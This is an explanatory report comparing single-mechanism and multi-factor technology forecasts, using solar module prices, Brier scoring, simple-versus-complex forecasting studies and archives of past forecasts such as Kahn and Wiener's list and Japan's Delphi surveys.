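# The track record of single-mechanism and multi-factor technology forecasts

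## What are the two styles of forecast, and how can they be compared?

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines, materials and techniques will do, when they will arrive, what they will cost and how widely people will use them. It became a structured discipline after the Second World War. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces the modern form to a 1945 report for the US Army Air Forces, whose successors wanted to know which inventions would matter in the next war. Companies adopted forecasting in the 1960s and 1970s, and companies and governments now use it to plan investments.

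Technology forecasters reason in two main styles. A single-mechanism forecast relies on one driver that the forecaster expects to outweigh everything else. For example, a forecaster might predict that a product will keep getting cheaper because manufacturers learn by making it. A multi-factor forecast combines the effects of several causes, conditions or obstacles.

Trend extrapolation belongs to neither style, though people often group it with the first. The forecaster measures how fast something has changed and extends the line. The slope reflects the combined effect of past causes, such as cheaper materials and larger factories, without identifying them separately. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is an example. The National Research Council lists extrapolation and causal models as separate methods, and warns that extrapolation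 becomes unreliable when the forces behind a trend change.

### One price, forecast three ways

One example of a quantity to forecast is the price of a solar module (the panel without mounting or installation) in mid-2036. SMM's *H1 2026 Overseas PV Market Review* (2026) reports Chinese export prices of $0.108 to $0.112 per watt at the end of June 2026, or about 11 cents.

The trend line uses only past prices, "with no direct information about the underlying technology-specific stories", as Farmer and Lafond (2015) put it in *How predictable is technological progress?* They found that solar module prices had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, and continuing at that rate gives about 4 cents in 2036. They treat the price as a random walk with a downward drift. On a logarithmic scale, each year's price is last year's plus a fixed step and noise, and the noise accumulates. With the noise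 they measured for solar, the 95% range for 2036 is about 1 to 17 cents, so panels could be more expensive than today's without contradicting the forecast.

One such mechanism is Wright's law, the pattern in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) puts the fall for solar modules at about 20% per doubling since the 1970s. To use this rate, a forecaster must also predict how many panels the world will build. If cumulative production doubles three times in ten years, a cost of 11 cents falls to 11 × 0.8³, or 5.6 cents; if it doubles only once, the cost falls to 8.8 cents. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) distinguishes the trend line's unconditional forecast from the Wright's law forecast, which holds only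 for a given growth of production.

While production grows exponentially, the trend line and Wright's law give nearly the same forecasts, which is why people confuse them. The forecasts diverge when growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) calculate in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Their median forecast for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour using the trend line, and $12 to $15 using Wright's law with plausible rates of building.

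Production may not be what made panels cheap. Kavlak and colleagues split the price fall between 1980 and 2012 into its causes and found that research and development mattered most, with economies of scale close behind after 2001 and learning on the factory floor contributing less. If a curve relates price only to production, gains from research look like effects of production. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) cites a case in which a three-factor model cut the learning effect from 21% per doubling to 15.6%. At 15.6%, the panel would cost 6.6 cents after three doublings. A learning curve therefore counts as a single-mechanism forecast only when the forecaster claims that production causes the fall. Someone who only fits the curve and extends it is extrapolating a trend, using production instead of time as the variable.

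A forecaster who wants to combine several factors can find many in the trade press. PV Tech's *What is dictating solar module price increases?* lists silver, polysilicon (the purified silicon that goes into cells), glass, aluminium, and energy and water. Shaw (2026), in *The factors shaping Chinese module prices*, reports that manufacturers sold below cost in 2024 and 2025, at 7 to 9 cents, which they are unlikely to be able to do indefinitely. pv magazine's *China PV module prices expected to hit $0.12/W in H2* (2026) gives a real forecast of this type, which takes into account the end of an export tax rebate, a rush of early orders and persistent oversupply. For 2036, suppose the forecaster allows 4 cents of savings from better cells and manufacturing, then adds back one cent each for silver, energy and the end of below-cost selling, which gives a forecast of 10 cents. These amounts are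 invented, but each is modest and easy to defend, and the three additions cancel most of the savings.

Many forecasts mix the two styles. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of wind power into parts and forecast each part from its own history. Turbine prices have fallen by about 4% a year, while the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen at all, so the combined forecast flattens towards a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. A single trend line fitted to the total cost would have no floor. The forecast has a multi-factor structure, but each part is an extrapolation, so anyone classifying it has to decide which of those features its conclusion mainly depends on.

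### How a list of factors becomes a forecast

When obstacles come one after another, the forecaster adds up the delays. If a reactor needs three years for a licence, six for construction and two for a grid connection, it opens in eleven years. If the grid connection can be built during construction, the reactor opens in nine, so adding the delays gives too late a date when steps can overlap. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* uses this method to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company does, only much faster and more cheaply. It estimates when AI will reach the top of a benchmark of AI research tasks, then adds the time needed to get from there to real-world work. It also forecasts the same milestone by extending the trend in the length of tasks that AI completes, which allows an unusually direct comparison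 of the two methods.

When several conditions must all hold, the forecaster multiplies their probabilities. Five conditions at 80% each give 0.8⁵, or about 33%. This is correct only if each 80% is the probability of that condition *given that the earlier ones hold*. Several conditions often share a cause. For example, a government that pays for a factory will probably also grant its permit. If all five conditions always held or failed together, the right answer would be 80%. The product is also too low if the technology could arrive by a route that skips one of the conditions. Splitting a condition into smaller ones lowers the result further, unless the forecaster raises the probability of each to compensate.

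The remaining method is to look for the scarcest input. A factory with enough polysilicon for 50 million panels, glass for 80 million and frames for 100 million can make 50 million panels, and doubling the glass would not raise that number. An input limits production in this way only if it has no substitute. The consultancy Intertek CEA, quoted by PV Tech, calls polysilicon "a critical input with no viable substitutes" in standard modules. Silver is a larger part of the cost, but manufacturers are trying to replace it with copper, at some risk of corrosion, so a silver shortage would raise the price of panels without capping their number.

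Economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies and call the limiting factors "weak links". *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) does this for the United States. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Such a forecast rests on one limiting factor, but the forecaster has to check every factor to find it, so it counts here as multi-factor.

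### Calibration and the Brier score

Probability forecasts have to be scored differently from yes-or-no predictions. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts this way. When forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time.

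Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, also proposed the score that now bears his name. For each event, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result; the score is the average of these squares. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and saying 50% every time earns 0.25. (Brier's original version counted both the event and its opposite, so its values are twice as large.)

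Here are two imaginary forecasters and five predictions about an imaginary technology.

| Event | Ana's probability | Ben's probability | Happened? | Ana's squared error | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price halves | 95% | 80% | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| Yearly sales double | 95% | 80% | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| A rival product takes the lead | 5% | 20% | No | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| Makers stop using silver | 95% | 60% | No | 0.9025 | 0.36 |
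| A factory opens in Africa | 95% | 60% | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| **Brier score (average)** | | | | **0.18** | **0.13** |

Both were on the right side of 50% four times out of five. Ben has the better score because Ana was almost certain about the silver, and that one miss makes up nearly all of her total. Ana was overconfident because she was 95% sure each time but right 80% of the time. Ben, whose confidence averaged 72%, was a little too cautious. Five events are far too few to draw conclusions from. If the makers had stopped using silver, Ana would have had the better score, 0.0025 to Ben's 0.09.

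Squaring the distance rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is p but announces q. The expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. Kolassa points out in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that a score using the unsquared distance would push forecasters towards 0% and 100%.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, anyone can be calibrated by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every morning. Kolassa shows this by splitting the score, which equals a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones, plus a term for the difficulty of the questions. In a worked example with 64 forecasts, these terms are 0.012, 0.061 and 0.249, which gives a score of about 0.20. The difficulty term depends only on how often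 the events happen and is highest when they happen half the time, so two equally skilled people who answered different questions can get very different scores.

### What a fair comparison needs

Forecasters using either style therefore have to answer the same question. "The price of a solar panel in 2036" is too vague. Chinese exporters were charging about 11 cents a watt in June 2026, yet S&P Global reports that President Trump has set a floor of 38 cents on modules imported into the United States. A forecaster who means the American price and one who means the Chinese price could both be right, or both wrong, without disagreeing about anything. The question needs a resolution rule that states in advance which published figure will settle it and whether to correct for inflation. For example, it could ask whether SMM's export price will be below 5 cents a watt on 30 June 2036, in 2026 dollars.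 The trend line above implies a roughly 60% chance of that.

The forecasts should share a starting date as well as a due date, because later forecasters have more information. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier AI 2027 model did. Comparing the older model with a rival's newer forecast would partly measure the information gained between the two dates.

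A fair comparison also requires choosing the cases before anyone looks at the outcomes. Farmer and Lafond did this for trend lines by applying one fixed rule to every usable year in the cost records of 53 technologies and comparing each forecast with what happened next. This gave them more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. Nobody can test an expert's judgment on past data in the same way, because the expert already knows what happened. Trend lines therefore have a far larger tested record than either style of causal reasoning, and part of their good reputation may come from being so easy to test.

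Most of the older evidence fails these conditions. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed the record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead for a grantmaking foundation and concluded that it was hard to learn much from it. One reason was that many forecasts were vague. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is hard to score because nobody specified how accurate "reliable" was, whereas a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to score. Few of the forecasters gave probabilities, which are needed to measure calibration or calculate a Brier score, and few of the studies had a simple baseline to show whether the questions were hard.

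Famous predictions are even weaker evidence. Muehlhauser notes that writers list the successes or the failures depending on whether they think long-range forecasting works. The thousands of forecasts that were mildly right or mildly wrong are forgotten, so we can't calculate a success rate. Forecasters also choose their own methods. If more careful forecasters happen to prefer long lists of factors, those lists will look good even if the method itself doesn't help. Only randomly assigning methods would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the forecaster.

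People can change how they label a forecast once they know the result. Suppose panels do cost 4 cents in 2036. Someone who prefers simple explanations could credit learning by doing, while someone who prefers complicated ones could cite the many causes that Kavlak and colleagues found and count the result as a success for multi-factor thinking. Whoever labels the forecast has to rely on what the forecaster wrote at the time, and ideally should not know the outcome.

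These difficulties also affect the dispute about AI takeoff, the period when AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. People who expect a fast takeoff rely mainly on one feedback loop, recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. People who expect a slow takeoff point to bottlenecks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously economists take those bottlenecks.

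## Should one cause or many forecast better in principle?

Adding a real bottleneck to a forecast can make it less accurate, because the forecaster has to estimate how much the bottleneck matters, and the error in that estimate may be larger than the error from ignoring it. Statisticians call this the trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the error from building a forecast wrongly, for example by leaving out something that matters, and more data doesn't remove it. Variance is the error from estimating quantities from limited data, since a different sample would have given a different forecast. The expected squared error is the square of the bias, plus the variance, plus noise that no method can predict.

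Suppose two forecasters agree about the main driver of solar panel prices. The first ignores everything else, including a rise in the cost of silver that adds 0.3 cents per watt. Omitting silver adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the squared error. The second includes silver and nine other factors, with a typical error of 0.15 cents on each. If these errors are independent, they partly cancel and add 10 × 0.15², or 0.225, in total. The ten estimates therefore add more error than omitting silver does, even though all ten factors are real.

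If all ten errors have the same sign, they sum to 1.5 cents and add 2.25 to the squared error, ten times the 0.225 that independent errors would add on average. This could happen if the forecaster took all ten figures from one optimistic trade association. For cases in between, the average addition is ns²[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of factors, s is the typical error and ρ is the correlation between errors. Even a correlation of 0.2 raises the addition from 0.225 to 0.63.

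More data can reverse the result. Sampling errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data would halve each error to 0.075 cents. Ten independent errors of that size add 0.056 to the expected squared error, less than the 0.09 from ignoring silver. Omissions can also push the error in the same direction. A forecaster who ignores four obstacles that each add 0.3 cents is off by 1.2 cents, which adds 1.44 to the squared error.

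### Decision rules that ignore most of the evidence

In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) reviewed cases in which simple rules that ignore some of the evidence saved effort and were also more accurate, although people usually assume that ignoring evidence reduces accuracy. With one such rule, "take the best", a forecaster compares two options on one clue, or cue, at a time, starting with the most reliable, and chooses based on the first cue that differs. Someone guessing which of two batteries will sell more might look only at price, and turn to weight only if the prices were equal. With another rule, tallying, the forecaster counts the cues in favour of each option, treating them all as equally important.

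The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued for equal weights in the 1970s. An equal-weight model puts every variable on a common scale and adds them up. The forecaster has to know which variables matter and the direction of each one's effect, but not its size. Equal weights are almost certainly wrong, which creates some bias, but they add no variance because nobody has to estimate them from limited data.

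*"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2003) starts from a proof by Martignon and Hoffrage that take-the-best is optimal if each cue outweighs all the less important cues combined. Weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 meet this condition. Weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 do not, because take-the-best would wrongly choose an option favoured only by the first cue, which scores 0.4, over an option favoured by the other two, which scores 0.6.

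Three yes-or-no cues give eight possible kinds of option and 28 pairs to compare. Under the second set of weights, take-the-best gets 27 pairs right. Tallying ties on six pairs, where it guesses, and gets the other 22 right, so it averages 25. Tallying first and using take-the-best to break ties gets all 28 right. These scores are high partly because the task is easy. In 19 of the pairs, one option is at least as good on every cue, so any sensible rule picks it. When Hogarth and Karelaia added noise, take-the-best did little better than a rule that picks such options and otherwise guesses.

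Those calculations assume that the forecaster already knows the order of the cues. In *Learning From Small Samples*, Şimşek and Buckmann trained each method on examples from 63 real data sets, on subjects from medicine to transport. Tallying was generally the most accurate when there were very few examples, because it only has to learn the direction of each cue, and a few examples are usually enough for that. Take-the-best also has to rank the cues, and regression has to estimate a weight for each. When the methods learned from half of each data set, regression was right 74.7% of the time, take-the-best 74.3%, a single cue 73.4% and tallying 72.5%.

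So with very little data, a rule that used many causes did better. A forecaster who relies on one cause has to pick the right one, which also takes evidence. The single cue overtook the tally only once there was enough data to identify it, and even then all the methods were within about two percentage points of each other. The task was also to choose between two options, whereas technology forecasters usually have to give a date or an amount, for which the size of each effect matters more.

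Whether one variable can beat many also depends on how correlated the cues are. Hogarth and Karelaia's *Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables* lists this among the main factors, along with how unequal the cues are in reliability. If later cues mostly repeat the first, the forecaster loses little by using only the first. Tallying ignores correlation, as *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) notes, so it would count the same surge in sales five times if five cues reflected it.

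### The evidence for simplicity

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, collected 97 comparisons from 32 papers. The simpler method was more accurate or about as accurate in 81 of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods had 27% more error on average. They call their assessments "crude" because the papers defined simplicity in different ways, but they conclude that nobody has yet shown a need for complexity.

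They define a simple method as one that the people using the forecast can understand, however many variables it has. Breaking a problem into parts and averaging several forecasts both count as simple. One of their strongest examples is a model of American presidential elections that gives equal weight to 27 causal variables. It had 48% less error than the typical regression model, but by this report's definitions it is a multi-factor forecast.

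Green and Armstrong's definition favours their result in several ways. Under it, the gains from averaging and from equal weights count as gains from simplicity. When they asked other researchers for studies that contradicted their result, they set most of the suggestions aside because those studies measured complexity by the number of variables. They were also mainly interested in simple methods that experiments had already shown to work, but did not hold complex methods to the same test. They argue that the comparison was, if anything, unfair to simplicity, because many of the simple methods in the papers were not the best available.

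Most of the comparisons also have little to do with causes, since 62 of the 97 involve extrapolation and only 23 involve causal models. In one causal study that bears directly on the question, Nikolopoulos and colleagues forecast television audiences for sporting events with a regression on a single cause, estimated from 34 past broadcasts. It had 37% less error than regressions with more causes. The election model did better with more causes, but both results fit the bias and variance argument. Adding causes hurt when the forecasters had to estimate a separate weight for each from a few dozen cases, and helped when they used equal weights.

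### The Makridakis competitions

Green and Armstrong rely heavily on the competitions that the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began organising around 1980. Entrants receive the early part of many data series, such as monthly sales, and forecast the rest. In the first competition, with 1,001 series, the two simplest suitable methods had 34% less error than the more complex ones. One assumed no change apart from the seasons, and the other was exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent values more weight. In the second competition, simple methods had 27% less error than a group that included five experts with information about causes.

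The advantage shrank to about 1% in the third competition, published in 2000. Green and Armstrong attribute this to entrants learning from the earlier results and submitting simpler methods.

More complex methods won the later competitions. The fourth, in 2018, used 100,000 series. Slawek Smyl, an engineer at Uber, won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network. His forecasts had about 10% less error than an average of simple methods, which none of the six entries that used only machine learning beat. In the fifth, in 2020, entrants forecast more than 40,000 series of Walmart sales and could use prices, promotions and the calendar. The winner combined machine-learning models built from many decision trees and beat the best simple benchmark by more than 20%.

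These results refute the claim that complex methods never forecast better, but they are consistent with the trade-off. The winning models learned from thousands of series at once, so they estimated each quantity from far more data than a single series could supply. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series*, had found something similar on a smaller scale. Choosing a separate method for each series helped most within groups of similar series, and when the methods' relative accuracy was stable over time. Technology forecasters rarely have such conditions. Each technology, such as the transistor, has only one history, and Farmer and Lafond's archive of cost records covers 53 technologies.

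### Does breaking a judgment into parts help?

A forecaster with no data to fit can still divide a hard question into easier ones. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested this by randomly assigning 280 people either to estimate a quantity directly or to estimate several components, which they then combined by arithmetic. The study used ten quantities. The table gives the typical error for seven of them as a ratio, so an estimate of half or twice the true value is off by a factor of 2.

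| Quantity | True value | Direct estimate off by a factor of | Estimate from parts off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents a year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
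| Argentine immigrants to the US a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting the question into parts improved estimates for five of the six very large numbers, often greatly, but worsened them for three of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that decomposition helps when the target is both extreme and uncertain, the parts are easier to estimate than the whole, and the errors in the parts don't share a direction. Errors that share a direction compound when the parts are multiplied, so two overestimates of 20% produce an overestimate of 44%.

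The question about Argentine immigrants failed these tests. People disagreed about the parts as much as about the answer, and many misjudged one of the parts, the US population, by a factor of about two. Looking up the population would have removed that error. So in practice, a list of factors is more reliable when the forecaster can measure some of them instead of guessing.

These were one-off estimates of existing facts, and controlled tests on actual forecasts are scarce. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a forum post, quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues that found only a few such tests. In one, people forecast a data series more accurately when they judged the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately. The review also warns that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when making so many judgments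 tires people out. The post points out that splitting up a data series is quite unlike multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities, the kind of decomposition it set out to check. A reader added that people who split a question also think about it for longer, so any gain might come from the extra effort.

Researchers can now run such tests on AI models, which can answer hundreds of questions. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2024 on 100 questions, using 38 different sets of instructions. Telling the models to break the event into parts worsened the Brier score by 0.007, too little to distinguish from chance. Telling them to reason in Bayesian steps, updating a starting probability with each piece of evidence, worsened it by 0.03, which was statistically significant.

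In a newer experiment, reported in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI system write three to five subquestions for each of 500 questions, then research and forecast them before answering the main one. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. When they redrew the set of questions at random thousands of times, the subquestions helped in 94.4% of the draws. This is suggestive, but weaker evidence than the word "significant" in the abstract implies. The subquestions also led to extra research, most of it done two days later, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of splitting the question from the benefit of having more information.

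A forecaster also has to choose the right parts. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked AI models to name the factual questions that would decide their forecasts. They then generated many forecasts of the same event and looked for the questions on which those forecasts disagreed. The two lists overlapped less than they would have after a random shuffle of the items between them. For one basketball game, a model named free throws as a possible deciding factor, but its forecasts differed over how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game. If people have the same difficulty, a careful list of obstacles may omit the assumption on which its writer's forecast most depends.

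### When each style should do better

The amount of data limits how many quantities a forecaster can usefully estimate. With a few dozen comparable cases, a forecast that fits ten weights should be less accurate than one based on a single well-chosen cause, and less accurate than one that weights several causes equally. With thousands of cases, the fitted model should be the most accurate. For a new technology with almost no history, a single cause has no special advantage in theory, because the forecaster has little evidence for choosing it. The choice would have to be justified by knowledge from outside the data, such as physical limits or a well-tested law.

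A single-mechanism forecast should do well if its driver outweighs the combined effect of everything left out, and keeps doing so until the date it predicts for. Falling manufacturing costs could dominate the price of a solar panel for thirty years, then stop doing so once the remaining cost is mostly silver and glass. A mechanism's good record is therefore weaker evidence when the forecast extends into conditions the record doesn't cover.

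A multi-factor forecast should do well when its parts rest on separate measurements, so that their errors are largely unrelated. It should do badly if one person's caution or enthusiasm affects every cost, delay or probability in it. Adding more estimates doesn't reduce a shared error. In the formula above, the expected squared error of an average of n estimates never falls below ρs², however large n becomes, and the error of a sum keeps growing.

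## What do archives of old technology forecasts show?

Since the 1970s, researchers have compared thousands of old technology forecasts with what happened. They recorded the subject of each forecast and sometimes the method, such as a trend line, a computer model or a panel of experts. None recorded how many causes the forecaster had considered, so these archives give only indirect evidence about the track records of single-mechanism and multi-factor forecasts.

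### Forecasts about computing did best

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each one from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" An innovation counted as correct if its average rating was 2 or better. About 45% of the innovations met this standard. The share was about 80% in computing and communication and less than about half in the other fields. The best-rated predictions included home satellite broadcasts and the "pervasive business use of computers". The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

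The overall figure doesn't depend much on who did the judging. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, scored the same list alone and found that 49% had clearly come true by 2000 and another 25% were close.

Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concludes that they probably meant this literally. Kahn and Wiener also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, at odds of up to five to one, or 83%, so they must have considered those on the first list more than 83% likely.

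Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to trends already visible in 1967. The technologies behind computers and communication had been getting more capable and cheaper for some time, so a forecaster could assume that they would continue to improve. He also suggests that such trends last because falling costs make it cheaper to innovate, which lets more people contribute and keeps costs falling.

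*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored forecasts from the 1990s and found an average accuracy of 0.87 for information technologies, such as sensors and networks, and 0.65 for physical ones, such as guns and vehicles. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but its data did not explain why.

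Albright's explanation is less certain than the pattern. He proposed it after seeing the results, and it rests on one successful field out of nine. A proper test would list every trend visible in each of the nine fields in 1967 and count how many continued. The wording of the forecasts may also explain some of the gap. Businesses already used computers in 1967, so "pervasive" use required only wider adoption, whereas human hibernation required a discovery.

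Even if Albright is right, the result supports trend extrapolation, not single-mechanism or multi-factor forecasting. His feedback loop is a single mechanism, but he described it in 2002, when the outcome was known. Kahn and Wiener chose innovations for which "a responsible opinion can be found", so their list collects other people's views, whatever methods those people used.

### Trend lines, models and experts

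The most detailed comparison of methods comes from the Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became part of Bryce Space and Technology. Its analysts first scored about 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense, in a study that Fye and colleagues published. They then enlarged the sample, and Carie Mullins wrote up the larger study in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech forecasting retrospective analysis and what it says about predicting technology* (2026), the team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Numeric trends were the most accurate of the eight methods, six of which did better than random guessing.

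The analysts counted a forecast as a success if its predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule to 435 forecasts from 16 documents, each looking ten or more years ahead. The forecasts covered population, the economy, energy and the environment as well as technology. The table gives the results for the five methods with enough forecasts to compare. The last two columns leave out twelve outliers.

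| Method | Forecasts checked | Right within the time allowed | Came true at any date | Average error when it came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% | 69% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years |
| Scenarios | 133 | 30% | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Experts | 61 | 16% | 33% | 10.1 years |

Each method's score depends on a handful of documents, so the ranking is less clear than it looks. Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts come from a 1964 report by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. All the qualitative trend forecasts come from one NASA report. Another NASA report, *Outlook for Space*, supplied 19 of the 38 successful quantitative forecasts. Without it, the success rate for quantitative trends falls from 48% to 37%, about the same as for models.

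The mix of subjects also differed between methods. Economic forecasts, which had the lowest success rate at 18%, made up about a third of the model forecasts but only about a tenth of the quantitative trend forecasts, so the models may have scored lower partly because their subjects were harder to forecast.

Mullins's statistical tests treat every forecast as independent, although forecasts in one report share authors, assumptions and a date, so the tests may overstate significance. Even so, forecasts based on quantitative trends did significantly better only than those from scenarios and experts. The gap between trends and models was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

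Mullins also concludes that every method beat random guessing, but the experts scored below the 21% success rate she estimates for guessing. Her test started from the assumption that each method was at least as good as guessing. The data were too few to reject that assumption, which doesn't show that the experts did better than guessing.

### Whether something will happen, and when

Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. A forecast can be right about an event but wrong about its timing, as when the event happens fifteen years late. New Space Economy suggests that the difference arises because specialists know which technical goals are feasible, while the date also depends on money, regulation and suppliers.

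The 2018 figures don't show the same result. Only a third of the expert forecasts had come true at any date, the lowest share in the table. But nearly all of these forecasts came from one report, so they are weak evidence against experts in general.

A much larger record of expert forecasts comes from Japan, where the government has surveyed experts about the next 30 years of science and technology roughly every five years since 1971. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questionnaire at least twice and see a summary of the group's answers in between. The first five surveys list more than 4,000 possible developments. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that panels of experts judged that about 70% had been fully or partly realised by the end of 2009. The panels didn't compare the predicted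 dates with the actual ones because the actual dates were often hard to establish.

Most of the developments in that 70% were only partly realised. In its *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), the Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research foundation, reports how many developments had been realised about 20 years after each survey. The share of developments fully realised fell from 28% for the first survey to 10% for the fifth, while the share partly realised rose from 36% to 58%. Yokoo notes that the later surveys included more basic science, which may explain some of the change. The institute's newer *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) assessed 1,596 developments, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, and again found about 70% fully or partly realised.

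The panels could rate a forecast "partly realised" when little of it had come true. In 2009 they gave that rating to the forecasts that artificial intelligence would imitate the brain's thought processes and that scientists would explain how human emotion arises in the brain.

Yokoo's examples include large timing errors in both directions. In 1977 the experts expected that a way to stop cancer from spreading would be found by 1993. Each later survey gave a later date, and the ninth, in 2009, put general clinical use in 2032. Just before a Scottish team announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, the experts in the sixth survey predicted that scientists would clone livestock from body cells in 2015. In life science, 29 of the 46 developments that the fifth survey had forecast for after 2010 were at least partly realised before then.

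Researchers also disagree about how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. According to Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues found success rates of 38 to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and only 14% beyond that. In 2018, Mullins found almost no difference, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20. Both studies used the 30% rule, which allows a ten-year forecast to be off by three years in either direction and a thirty-year forecast by nine. A constant success rate therefore still means larger errors, in years, for longer forecasts. The 2018 sample also included many population forecasts, and populations change slowly.

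### Why the success rates differ so much

| Archive | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Average expert rating of 2 or better | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues, over ten years ahead | Part of a sample of about 300 | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 14% |
| Mullins (2018) | 435 forecasts of ten years or more | Same rule | 35% |
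| Yokoo | Developments from five Japanese surveys | Fully or partly realised by the end of 2009 | About 70% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected around 2020 | Working system anywhere, with partial credit | 76% |

The scoring rules explain much of this range. Kott and Perconti, who held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, took their 81 forecasts from five sources, including a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available". Ten senior Army scientists then made a total of 637 assessments. A forecast counted as fully correct if anyone in a technologically advanced country had built and successfully tested the system, put it on sale or tried it in the field. The system didn't have to be widely used, and it could have arrived at any time before 2020.

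Of the same forecasts, 81% were rated at least half true, and 89% were judged to have remained promising directions for research. But a technology can remain promising for decades without working.

A list of correct predictions also omits whatever the forecasters failed to predict, so an army that prepared for all 81 technologies could still lose to a technology the forecasters missed. Kott and Perconti call this omission a "far more profound limitation" than the difficulty of judging vague statements.

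Muehlhauser's 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that commissioned Mullins's 2018 study, argues that such archives can't settle how accurate long-range forecasts are. Besides vague wording, missing probabilities, the lack of a simple baseline and forecasters' freedom to choose their own methods, he gives three reasons:

- The facts needed to check a forecast may not exist. One 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources that Mullins's team found counted people aged 15 and over, and the sources disagreed substantially.
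- Forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody had planned to check their work.
- Past forecasters answered different kinds of questions, with different training, so their record may not apply to forecasts made today.

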